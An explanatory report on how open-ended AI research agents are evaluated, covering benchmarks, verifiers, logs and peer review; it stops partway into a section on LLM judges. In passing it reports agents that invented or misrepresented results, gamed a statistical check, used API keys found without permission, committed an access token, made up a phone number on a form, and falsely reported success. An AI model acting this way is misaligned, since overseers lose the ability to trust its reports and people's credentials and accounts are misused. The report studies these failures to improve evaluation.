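# Evaluating open-ended AI research agents: quality, safety, cost and oversight

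## What is an open-ended research agent, and what should its evaluation tell us?

An open-ended research agent is an AI system that chooses its own next steps on a research question with no answer or scoring rule fixed in advance. Given a question and a budget, it can search the literature, form hypotheses, write and run code for experiments, analyse the results and draft a paper over several days with little human help. Outsiders can observe these agents best in machine learning, because the code, experiments and write-ups are all on a computer.

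The boundary between research agents and other AI systems is partly a convention. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and the system, rather than a person, selects the next action within that stage. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time while a researcher decides what to do next.

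An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, also called a harness. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory, subagents (further instances of a model with narrower jobs) and a loop that feeds the result of each action back in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. Changing the scaffold can change the result a good deal.

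### One run from start to finish

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run in detail. The team gave the agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public: can a language model's personality be split into traits that researchers can measure and control through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts? The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had five days, later extended to six, $3,000 of model usage, credits for renting graphics processors (GPUs), a Linux machine and access to the open web.

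To answer the question, the agent had to produce a method for shifting behaviour by changing weights, evidence on whether the shifts are independent of one another, and a test of whether they affect a behaviour it had not trained for. It reviewed the literature and planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. The first method quickly gave some positive results, and the agent dropped the other two after five hours.

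The agent chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), trained models on text showing each trait, and scored the outcome mainly by counting words typical of the trait. It had planned to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours. An early test showed no such effect, so the agent made the lack of an effect its finding and repeated the experiment on models of several sizes.

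The agent had a reviewing subagent that could see only the finished PDF and a conference review form. The first review rejected the paper with a score of three out of ten. The agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had demanded, then tested a rival technique on an equal training budget, and that comparison overturned the paper's main claim. It revised the paper, reported that it had finished, and rated its own work below the bar for acceptance. With the extra day, it used nine hours of computing to try a new method, which failed. It recorded the failure and stopped after spending little more than a third of its model budget. One of the original paper's authors graded the result as a conference reviewer would and rejected it.

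### Fixed metrics and open questions

Much of the published evidence on research agents concerns a different kind of work, in which the agent improves a metric that someone else chose. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to write the program that trains a small language model to a validation loss (prediction error on unseen text) below 3.28 in the least time on eight GPUs. The first programs took 45 minutes. According to *Aster* (2026), an agent of that name cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

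*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect's report on its own experiment in August 2026, covers 153 agent runs across 18 models on a variant that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from 3,290 steps. The best run, with Claude Fable 5, reduced this to 2,726, compared with the human record of 2,600.

This work takes judgement too. Prime Intellect found that the stronger models retested borderline results and went back to discarded ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, while weaker ones gave up on whole families of ideas after a single run. But bad judgement costs an agent steps, and the step count shows the loss. The personality run had no such number, and several of the choices that decided its worth do not arise in a speedrun at all:

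- **What the question means.** The agent took "trait" to mean a style of writing. The human authors, in *Persona Cartography* (2026), used the five dimensions by which psychologists describe human personality, such as extraversion and neuroticism. David Africa, the co-author who graded the agent's paper, objected that its traits looked hand-picked.
- **What counts as evidence.** The agent trained a model on cheerful text and then counted cheerful words. Africa called this kind of measure weak and potentially circular. A speedrun contestant never has to choose the measure.
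- **Whether to change the goal.** When the hoped-for effect failed to appear, the agent could have designed a better test, started again or written up the failure. A speedrun's goal stays put whatever happens.
- **How much to claim.** A speedrun record carries its own claim. The agent had to decide what a handful of null results entitled it to conclude.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the speedrun in its own work but acknowledges its limits. A good problem of this kind needs a well-defined outcome, fairly regular progress and results that are easy to check. METR warns that each requirement simplifies AI research in a way that could make agents look more useful than they are. Nobody knows how large the resulting error is. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of frontier AI development depends on open questions and how much consists of steadily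 improving known metrics. If it is mostly the latter, speedruns resemble frontier AI development more closely than they appear to.

### Verifiers before and after language models

A verifier is a check that can accept or reject an output, such as a software test, a proof checker, or a score on data that the agent has not seen. Prime Intellect built a careful one. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points that it could not alter. A program that the agent could not edit then accepted the claim only if the average loss fell below 3.27859, a result that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts. The company wrote these rules after models in earlier runs had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

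Even a working verifier accepts some wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, in which agents could pass without a correct repair on 7.7% of the tasks in one version and 5.2% in another. Noise can also inflate scores. In METR's speedrun experiment, two older models appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

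Early automated research systems had checks built in. According to the survey by Ding and colleagues, the Robot Scientist project automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genetics in 2004, and in 2009 its successor Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. These systems recorded their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form, so that others could audit every claim. From about 2013, automated machine learning searched for good algorithms and settings without human help, but within narrow search spaces and against criteria that a computer could check. Language-model agents can work autonomously on almost any question, but the techniques that make this possible (tool use, self-criticism and memory) do not ensure that anyone has independently checked a claim. The exceptions are mainly in formal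 mathematics, where a proof checker verifies results. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for verifying that a finding was new.

### Logs, elicitation and construct validity

Without a verifier, an evaluator relies more on the log, the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and messages in one run. A finished paper reveals little about how it was produced. When Kirgis and colleagues read their logs, they found five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five, and none reached the final drafts. Someone who read only the papers would have had no reason to think this check mattered.

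Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and scaffold. Too little makes a capable model look weak. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and returned unreadable papers within a few days. In a pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use the OpenClaw scaffold effectively, so grading that pilot would have shown little about the model. A fault in OpenClaw also forced five restarts during the personality run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome. They repeated their other case study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. This is decent evidence that OpenClaw did not cause them, though they spent less effort tuning the second scaffold.

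Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability or property it is taken to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a developer who claims mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. Only further evidence can show how large the gap between the two is. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts that evidence by kind: whether the test covers the whole ability or just the part that is easy to measure, whether its scores agree with an outside criterion, and whether they track related measures but not unrelated ones. Test designers often skip this work. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), found that more than half used a contested definition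 of what they measured or gave no definition.

The speedrun has poor coverage as a measure of "research ability" because it leaves out every choice in the list above. It is a better measure of skill in running experiments. Opus 4.8 roughly illustrates how much the two can differ. Its best run in Prime Intellect's test closed 39% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, but the same model in a different scaffold wrote the rejected personality paper. One model on two tasks is weak evidence. To justify the broader label, someone would have to show that agents that do well on speedruns also do well on open questions.

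### Which decision needs which quantity

Validity also depends on what the score is for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. For research agents, four decisions matter most.

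| Decision | Quantity it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether to delegate a project | Typical quality of an ordinary run, and the human time needed to supervise and check it |
| Which agent to buy | Total cost of a usable result |
| What access to grant | Rate of harmful acts with that access |
| Whether a developer must add safeguards | Best-case ability after strong elicitation |

Typical quality and best-case ability can differ widely for the same agent. In an example from Anthropic, an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts. Over three attempts, the chance that all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The higher figure matters to a developer who fears what a determined user might achieve by trying repeatedly. A research lead can use it only if there is a way to pick out the good attempt. In a speedrun, the verifier does this with almost no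 extra work. On an open question, an expert has to read all three papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that grading in such depth takes specialists days.

A method can therefore suit one purpose but not another. Kirgis and colleagues granted the extra day because they wanted an upper bound on performance, which decisions about safeguards require. A manager who plans to hand over a project and return at the deadline instead needs to know what the agent had produced by then. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so its rankings describe good runs more than ordinary ones.

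The price of the model can be a small part of what a buyer pays to run a research agent. In most of METR's speedrun runs, experiments accounted for around 70 to 90% of the cost, so a cheaper model that wastes GPU time may cost more overall. METR argues for counting all spending in dollars, because a laboratory choosing between human and agent labour has to pay for all of it.

How much access an agent should have is a separate question, because an agent can do good work and still break a rule. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether an agent handled its task from whether it respected policy, and warns that a single evaluator may track the two very differently. In one of the runs that Kirgis and colleagues examined, the agent committed an access token, in effect a password, to the project's code repository, which a grade for the paper would not reflect. A few clean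 runs also can't establish that an agent is safe to trust with more access, because an agent that did something harmful in a fifth of its runs would still get through five in a row without incident about a third of the time.

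## What do research benchmarks measure, and how does real use differ?

People facing one of these four decisions usually start with a published benchmark score, because scores are easy to find and compare. A task-completion benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring whether, or how well, an agent finished each one. How useful a score is for a given decision depends on details that leaderboards leave out, such as what the agent had at the start and what earned points.

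### Inside a ResearchGym task

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym*, a benchmark that comes closer to real research than most. They started from 1,387 papers that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025, cut the list to 90 with automatic filters, and picked five by hand. For each paper, they kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines (the older methods the paper had set out to beat), but removed the paper's own method. The agent has to devise a new method that beats the baselines.

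One of the five tasks is about tokenization of materials science text. Tokenization splits text into the units a language model processes. The agent receives a code repository with the baselines in place, a description of the goal and rules, and a table of baseline scores with blank cells for its own results. It has 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model usage. It can search the web and the research literature and download models and data, but the web search excludes anything after October 2024 and blocks 160 addresses connected with the papers. The task has 12 sub-tasks, such as picking out named entities in a text, and one counts as primary.

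The agent can see the grading script, which uses the original paper's evaluation code, and can run it at any time. It cannot see the method that the human authors found. After the run, a second agent checks the logs and file changes for signs of cheating, such as edits to the grading script.

GPT-5 attempted each task three times and beat the best baseline in only one of the 15 runs. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. On the materials task, two of the three runs produced no valid result for the primary sub-task. The third scored about 42 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 84 for the baseline.

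In its one winning run, on a method for explaining time-series models, the agent also beat the human authors by an average of 7% across two versions of a metric. It was 27% better than the authors on one version and 13% worse on the other, where it also fell short of the baseline.

Scores relative to the human result need similar care. On the continual-learning task (training a model on new material without losing the old), the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, which is 91% of the human authors' 88.0%. The baseline in the repository already reached 86.8%, so an agent that submitted the baseline unchanged would have scored 99%.

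Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested what held the agent back. Giving the best run of each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the outcome. On two tasks, they gave the agent a hint about the core idea of the withheld method. The agent implemented the idea but still fell short of the baselines. They conclude that carrying out experiments is a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas. The ideas were not impressive either. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every method followed the same template. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, each in its developer's own scaffold, had similar trouble. These results describe agents built on models that are now about a year old or older.

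### Seven benchmarks compared

Other benchmarks cover different parts of research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, which has learned only to continue text, and ten hours on one GPU to train it for a particular test. *AstaBench* (2025), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is broader, with over 2,400 problems in literature work, coding, data analysis and end-to-end discovery. The table lists these with four older benchmarks that Kirgis and colleagues and Garikaparthi and colleagues describe.

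| Benchmark | The agent's task | Who or what scores it | Cost information | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering problems in machine learning | Automatic verifier, with human experts for comparison | Budget of about $123 | No |
| MLE-bench | 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website | Automatic verifier, against the human leaderboard | Hardware and hours | No |
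| PaperBench | Replicate published machine-learning papers | LLM judge with a rubric, after the code has run | Budget of about $466 | No |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published results from the study's code and data | Automatic verifier | Budget of about $4 | No |
| PostTrainBench | Train four small models for seven tests | Test scores, plus an LLM judge that looks for cheating | Model and GPU costs | No, but cheating forfeits the gain |
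| AstaBench | Over 2,400 problems from across the research process | LLM judge with rubrics | Dollars beside each score | No |
| ResearchGym | Invent a method that beats a paper's baselines | The paper's own evaluation scripts | $10 to $20 of model usage | No, but an agent audits the logs for cheating |

Five of the seven benchmarks rely mainly on automatic scoring, so each of their tasks needs an outcome that someone could specify in advance. None has a score for harm, but Rank and colleagues saw agents find API keys (access codes for paid services) and use them without permission to generate training data.

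Agents now win medals in most of MLE-bench's competitions. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a medal rate of 70.7% within the standard 24 hours and 76.0% within 48, compared with 29.3% for an agent from 2025. Each of its figures comes from a single run, and the difference between 70.7% and 76.0% is four competitions.

A submission earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the humans who entered, which can produce odd cut-offs. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so gold requires exactly 1.0 and a submission scoring 0.99996 wins no medal. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In the same paper, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% of the time against 5.9%), but the second produced valid submissions more often and placed about ten percentile points higher on average. A research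 lead who wants a dependable assistant might well prefer the second agent.

PostTrainBench scores have risen quickly too. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, averaged 23.2%. By November, Claude Fable 5 had reached 41.8% in the same scaffold, according to Chen and colleagues. The developers' official versions of the same small models average 51.1%.

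The developers trained each model to be useful across many tasks, while the agent prepares it for one test, so the scores don't show that agents can do four-fifths of a post-training team's job. Preparing for a single test is how an agent at launch could reach 89% on a function-calling test where Google's official model had 67%. Part of the score also needs no training. Rank and colleagues raised the untrained models' score from 7.5% to 18.1% by putting worked examples in the prompt. Some of the early agents' gains may therefore have come from teaching the models the answer format.

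The top score on AstaBench's first leaderboard, in August 2025, was 53.0%. That figure is now out of date, as Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) covers newer tests of stronger models, including GPT-5.5.

### How far well-specified work has come

The strongest agents now rarely fail on problems that are fully specified and have easily checked answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from physicists in different areas of theory. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold with web access, got 49 of them right at an average cost of under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer.

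In one problem, the agent must compute the Page time (roughly, when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing) in a model with four spacetime dimensions. An earlier paper solved a similar case in five. The agent has to recognise the set-up from a short question, find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them numerically without failing at the end points. One of that paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem. Two weaker agents found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

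This result is hard to explain away. As far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers was public at the time, and Astra still solved 46 problems without web access. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Smaller doubts remain because each agent ran only once per condition, so a repeat could differ by a problem or two, and because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which could have leaked the answers.

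Other tests of well-specified work show similar results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which consists of scientific research workflows. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science. The launch tables include none of the seven benchmarks above. Well-specified work can also be very hard. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

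The physics problems leave out how a physicist arrives at a calculation. According to Chandra and colleagues, a theorist has to construct a theory, find the right question to ask about it, and turn that question into something computable before there is an answer to check. In their experience, current agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, and when they propose new problems they dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify this, so it is much weaker evidence than the 49 out of 50 result. It is consistent with the personality run, in which the agent found no effect and wrote up the null result.

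### Why scores can be too high or too low

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because a task specified precisely enough to test is also specified precisely enough to train for. For example, Harbor, the software Chandra and colleagues used to run their physics problems, is also a platform for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A model can become very good at work with a clear target and an automatic check without improving as much at work that has neither. Test questions also end up in training data, sometimes as close paraphrases. Unpublished problems guard against leaked answers, but they do not remove the advantage of having practised the same kind of task.

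Benchmark designers also remove practical obstacles before the agent starts. Garikaparthi and colleagues installed the software for each ResearchGym task in advance, so that a failure would reflect the agent's research ability and not a missing library. This is sensible for their purpose, but a researcher who wants to build on someone else's paper has to get the code running first, which can take a long time.

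*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this step. The agent gets a paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine with nothing relevant installed, not even GPU drivers. It has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, to set everything up. A hidden verifier then runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments and checks the output. Across 51 tasks, pass rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

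The failed runs are more informative than the pass rates. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own with time and steps left, and in 60 of those it reported success. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the code for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models, tried it on a toy example, reported success and stopped. The paper's real experiment then crashed because it needed a library that the toy example didn't use. The benchmark's hidden verifier catches this kind of failure, but someone who delegates the same job in real life has only the agent's report and discovers the problem later.

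The agents' false reports may be partly due to their instructions, which called for a simple test but left them to work out which experiment would count. A clearer goal might have prevented some of these reports, but it would also have made the test less like ordinary delegation, where people often leave such details unsaid.

Benchmark scores can also understate what an agent can do. An agent capable of a task may still fail because of a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an awkward website, and with hundreds of tasks, nobody can step in each time. The number of tasks also limits the budget for each one. Kapoor and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000. A company could hardly spend that much on every task in a large benchmark.

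The choice of scaffold can lower an agent's score even more than a tight budget does. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, roughly what the base models score with no training. Wang and colleagues ran all five of their models in a single scaffold, OpenHands, so some of them might have done better in another. Larger budgets have a less consistent effect. More time helped Pro² Agent but not the agent in ResearchGym.

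Kapoor and colleagues give reasons for both errors but don't estimate their size, which the cases above suggest varies a great deal between agents and tasks. If so, no standard adjustment can correct a benchmark score for real use.

### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues want to supplement benchmarks with "open-world evaluations," in which an agent attempts a long, messy, real-world task once or a few times and people judge the attempt mainly by reading the logs closely. Humans may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The boundary is loose, and Kapoor and colleagues include the C compiler experiment even though it ran in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), because it was a single long task with some human help and a qualitative verdict. The personality run belongs to a related type, the shadow evaluation, which the original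 paper's authors grade.

In Kapoor and colleagues' first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy of publishing than in the programming: signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public address, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, had a Mac virtual machine and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer programme. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model costs, and the team did two trial runs that stopped before submission. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that avoidable requests for human help would count against it.

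The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later without substantive objections, and it is now in the App Store. Model costs were about $991, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

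People had to step in five times. Four of these had nothing to do with the agent's ability. OpenClaw crashed once, and the others were mostly for steps that Apple reserves for humans. The fifth time, the agent could not find login credentials it had already received. It asked for help, then found another way to get access by itself.

Two defects were apparent only on closer inspection. Apple's review form required a phone number, which the agent did not have, and instead of asking for one it made up a number from a range reserved for fiction. The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing. Apple approved the submission anyway, along with a store screenshot that has visible formatting errors.

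A pass/fail score would have shown only that the app reached the store. Adding the total cost of $991 would have been of limited help, because that is about 40 times what it cost to build and submit the app. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could cut the total by a factor of ten. A count of the five human interventions would not have shown their causes. The invented phone number appeared only in the logs, where the team found it afterwards despite having checked on the agent every day. Someone had to use the app to discover that one of its switches didn't work.

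How much these omissions matter depends on the decision. An app store can learn a lot from the pass mark and the $25 about whether to expect large numbers of submissions from agents. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published. A company deciding whether to let an agent fill in official forms in its name most needs to know about the phone number.

The log does not make clear why the agent invented the number. It had been willing to ask for help with the credentials. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their own instructions, which discouraged such requests, may have led it to make something up. One run cannot establish the cause or show how often the same thing would happen in a hundred submissions.

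Nobody can repeat an open-world evaluation exactly, because websites and review queues change. A few runs are not enough to rank models, because the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other. Reading the logs takes expertise, and a log can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so even an automated search may miss something important. The verdict also depends on judgement. For example, Kapoor and colleagues counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, but they acknowledge that one could see it differently.

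Benchmarks remain the better tool for comparing agents or following progress from month to month, and their designers could learn more from the runs they already pay for. Wang and colleagues, for example, found the 60 false reports of success in DeployBench just by comparing what each agent wrote at the end with what the verifier found.

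## How can research be graded when there is no answer key?

A hidden verifier can expose a false report of success only if someone knows in advance what a correct result looks like. For most open-ended research nobody does, so graders use other checks, such as a reviewer's judgement, a second model's score or a rerun of the code. Passing some of these checks is much stronger evidence that a result is correct than passing others.

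Ding and colleagues rank checks by soundness (whether passing implies that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether an agent can pass without being right). The last column of the table gives a typical way for a wrong claim to pass.

| Level | Check | Typical use | How a wrong claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof checker | Formal mathematics | The formal statement differs from the claim people care about |
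| 2 | Executable test or held-out data | Coding, fitting equations | The test is too narrow, or a wrong mechanism gives the right number |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories | The instruments cannot detect the relevant difference |
| 4 | Tracing citations to their sources | Literature reviews | The source is real but does not support the conclusion |
| 5 | Learned verifier or proxy measure | Training by reward | The agent finds a flaw in the measure |
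| 6 | Human expert | Peer review | The expert misses an error, or the write-up misleads them |
| 7 | Agreement among agents | Multi-agent teams | The agents share a blind spot |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | LLM judges | The model favours text like its own |

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, no matter how confidently they are written. Testing a program's predictions on held-out data is a weaker check, because the program may predict correctly for the wrong reason. Physical experiments can also mislead. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them.

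The order of the middle levels is more debatable. Tracing citations ranks above expert judgement because it is closer to automatic and harder for an agent to influence. But an expert who reads the analysis can reject a paper whose citations are all in order, so a good expert's approval may be better evidence that the claim is true. Ding and colleagues treat checks that are harder to influence as also giving stronger evidence, which doesn't seem to hold here. Quality also varies within a level, so a careful expert is a better check than a software test that lets wrong repairs through.

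### Several levels in one paper

The ranking applies to individual claims, and one paper can contain claims from several levels. Ding and colleagues give the example of agents that run telescopes. Follow-up observations confirm or refute an agent's decision about where to look (level 3), but at best, only an expert's opinion can check its interpretation of a spectrum (level 6). Similarly, an agent that fits equations can show that its formula predicts held-out measurements, but it needs other evidence to show that the formula is the true physical law and not one of many that fit equally well.

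The personality paper mixes levels in the same way. Anyone with the code and models could rerun the experiments and confirm that training on cheerful text raised the count of cheerful words. Experts would have to judge whether that count measures cheerfulness. They would also have to judge whether the agent's test was good enough to support the finding that trained traits do not carry over to other behaviour. Checking any claim that the result is new would require a literature search.

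Ding and colleagues warn that readers tend to judge the rest of a paper by its best-checked claim. A reader who finds that the code runs and the numbers match may also trust the interpretation. An agent's own account of its work is the least reliable evidence. In EviBound, a 2025 audit that Ding and colleagues cite, a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them.

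### What a proof checker can settle

Recent results in mathematics show how much AI can do when its work can be checked rigorously. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, all produced by one unreleased model. One contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution.

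Human referees would need years to work through a batch like that. The Unique Games proof and many others came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed within weeks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

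Checking such a long proof is feasible because Lean's kernel, the code that tests each step against basic logical axioms, is short. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The groups also ran the checks on an inert export, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This defence against gaming would make sense for any proof that an AI agent had written.

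People still have to check that the computer verified the right theorem. This was quick for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched that statement.

Checking another of OpenAI's results took longer. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well founded. A committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on November 10. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the Lean code matched the problem. Its members do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

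OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September shows that a theorem and a paper's argument for it can have different levels of support. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore has the strongest kind of check, but people still need to check the argument in the paper.

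Empirical papers are harder to grade than formal proofs. A grader can check a proof from the text alone, but an empirical claim also depends on data, measurements and comparisons that may have flaws the grader cannot see in the text. Rerunning the code can show whether it produces the reported number, but not whether the baseline was fair or the number measures the right thing.

Failed attempts also matter when judging experimental results, though not when judging proofs. OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried, and this does not weaken any of the proofs it found. But if an agent runs 20 experiments and reports only the one that reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, its paper can be misleading even if every number in it is correct, because chance alone would produce about one such result.

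Famous problems are also easier to grade because mathematicians decided long ago that they were worth solving. When an agent chooses its own question, someone has to judge whether it was worth asking, because a proof checker can't distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one. Nor can it distinguish a proof that teaches people something from one that doesn't. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

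### Blind peer review

Some developers have sent their agents' papers to the same anonymous reviewers who judge human work. Kirgis and colleagues list two prominent cases. The company Sakana submitted three manuscripts by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped with the manuscript and replies to reviewers.

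The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested how reliable its acceptance decisions were in 2014 and 2021. Each time, two committees independently judged the same set of papers, about 10% of the submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of all the papers they both judged.

Peer review is still better than a lottery. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If both had chosen at random, the second would have rejected about 75% of the papers the first accepted, but it rejected only half. Peer review therefore provides some information about a paper, though a single acceptance provides less than its prestige suggests.

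Small differences of opinion can decide whether a paper is accepted, because so many lie close to the threshold. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analysed scores from ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, using a simple model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. For about 30% of submissions, the model's decision would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one level.

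Kirgis and colleagues also note that conferences have trouble matching papers with qualified reviewers, and that NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line. A reviewer with only a few hours for a paper may be unable to tell whether its finding is correct. This matters more for papers written by agents, because the PDF may show no sign that a result was invented.

A developer who submits an agent's paper to peer review to avoid the weaknesses of LLM judges may get an LLM judge anyway. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used labels from AI-detection software that classed 21% of all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

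Even excellent reviews would not prevent selective reporting. Agents can produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the developer submits 20, two will be accepted on average, and the chance of at least one acceptance is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The public would hear that an AI system's paper passed peer review, but not that most of the system's papers were rejected.

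This calculation treats the decisions as independent. Papers from one system probably share weaknesses, so the real chance of at least one acceptance is likely somewhat lower. Disclosing the number of submissions largely solves the problem, because readers can then judge how much an acceptance shows. AI Scientist-v2 is publicly known to have had one acceptance from three submissions. That establishes little, since a system with a 10% chance per paper would get at least one acceptance 27% of the time if the decisions were independent.

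### Language models as judges

LLM judges are popular mainly because they are cheap. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), 23,652 reviews of research papers cost about 5.8 cents each. At that price, a developer can grade every draft an agent writes, which no human panel could do.

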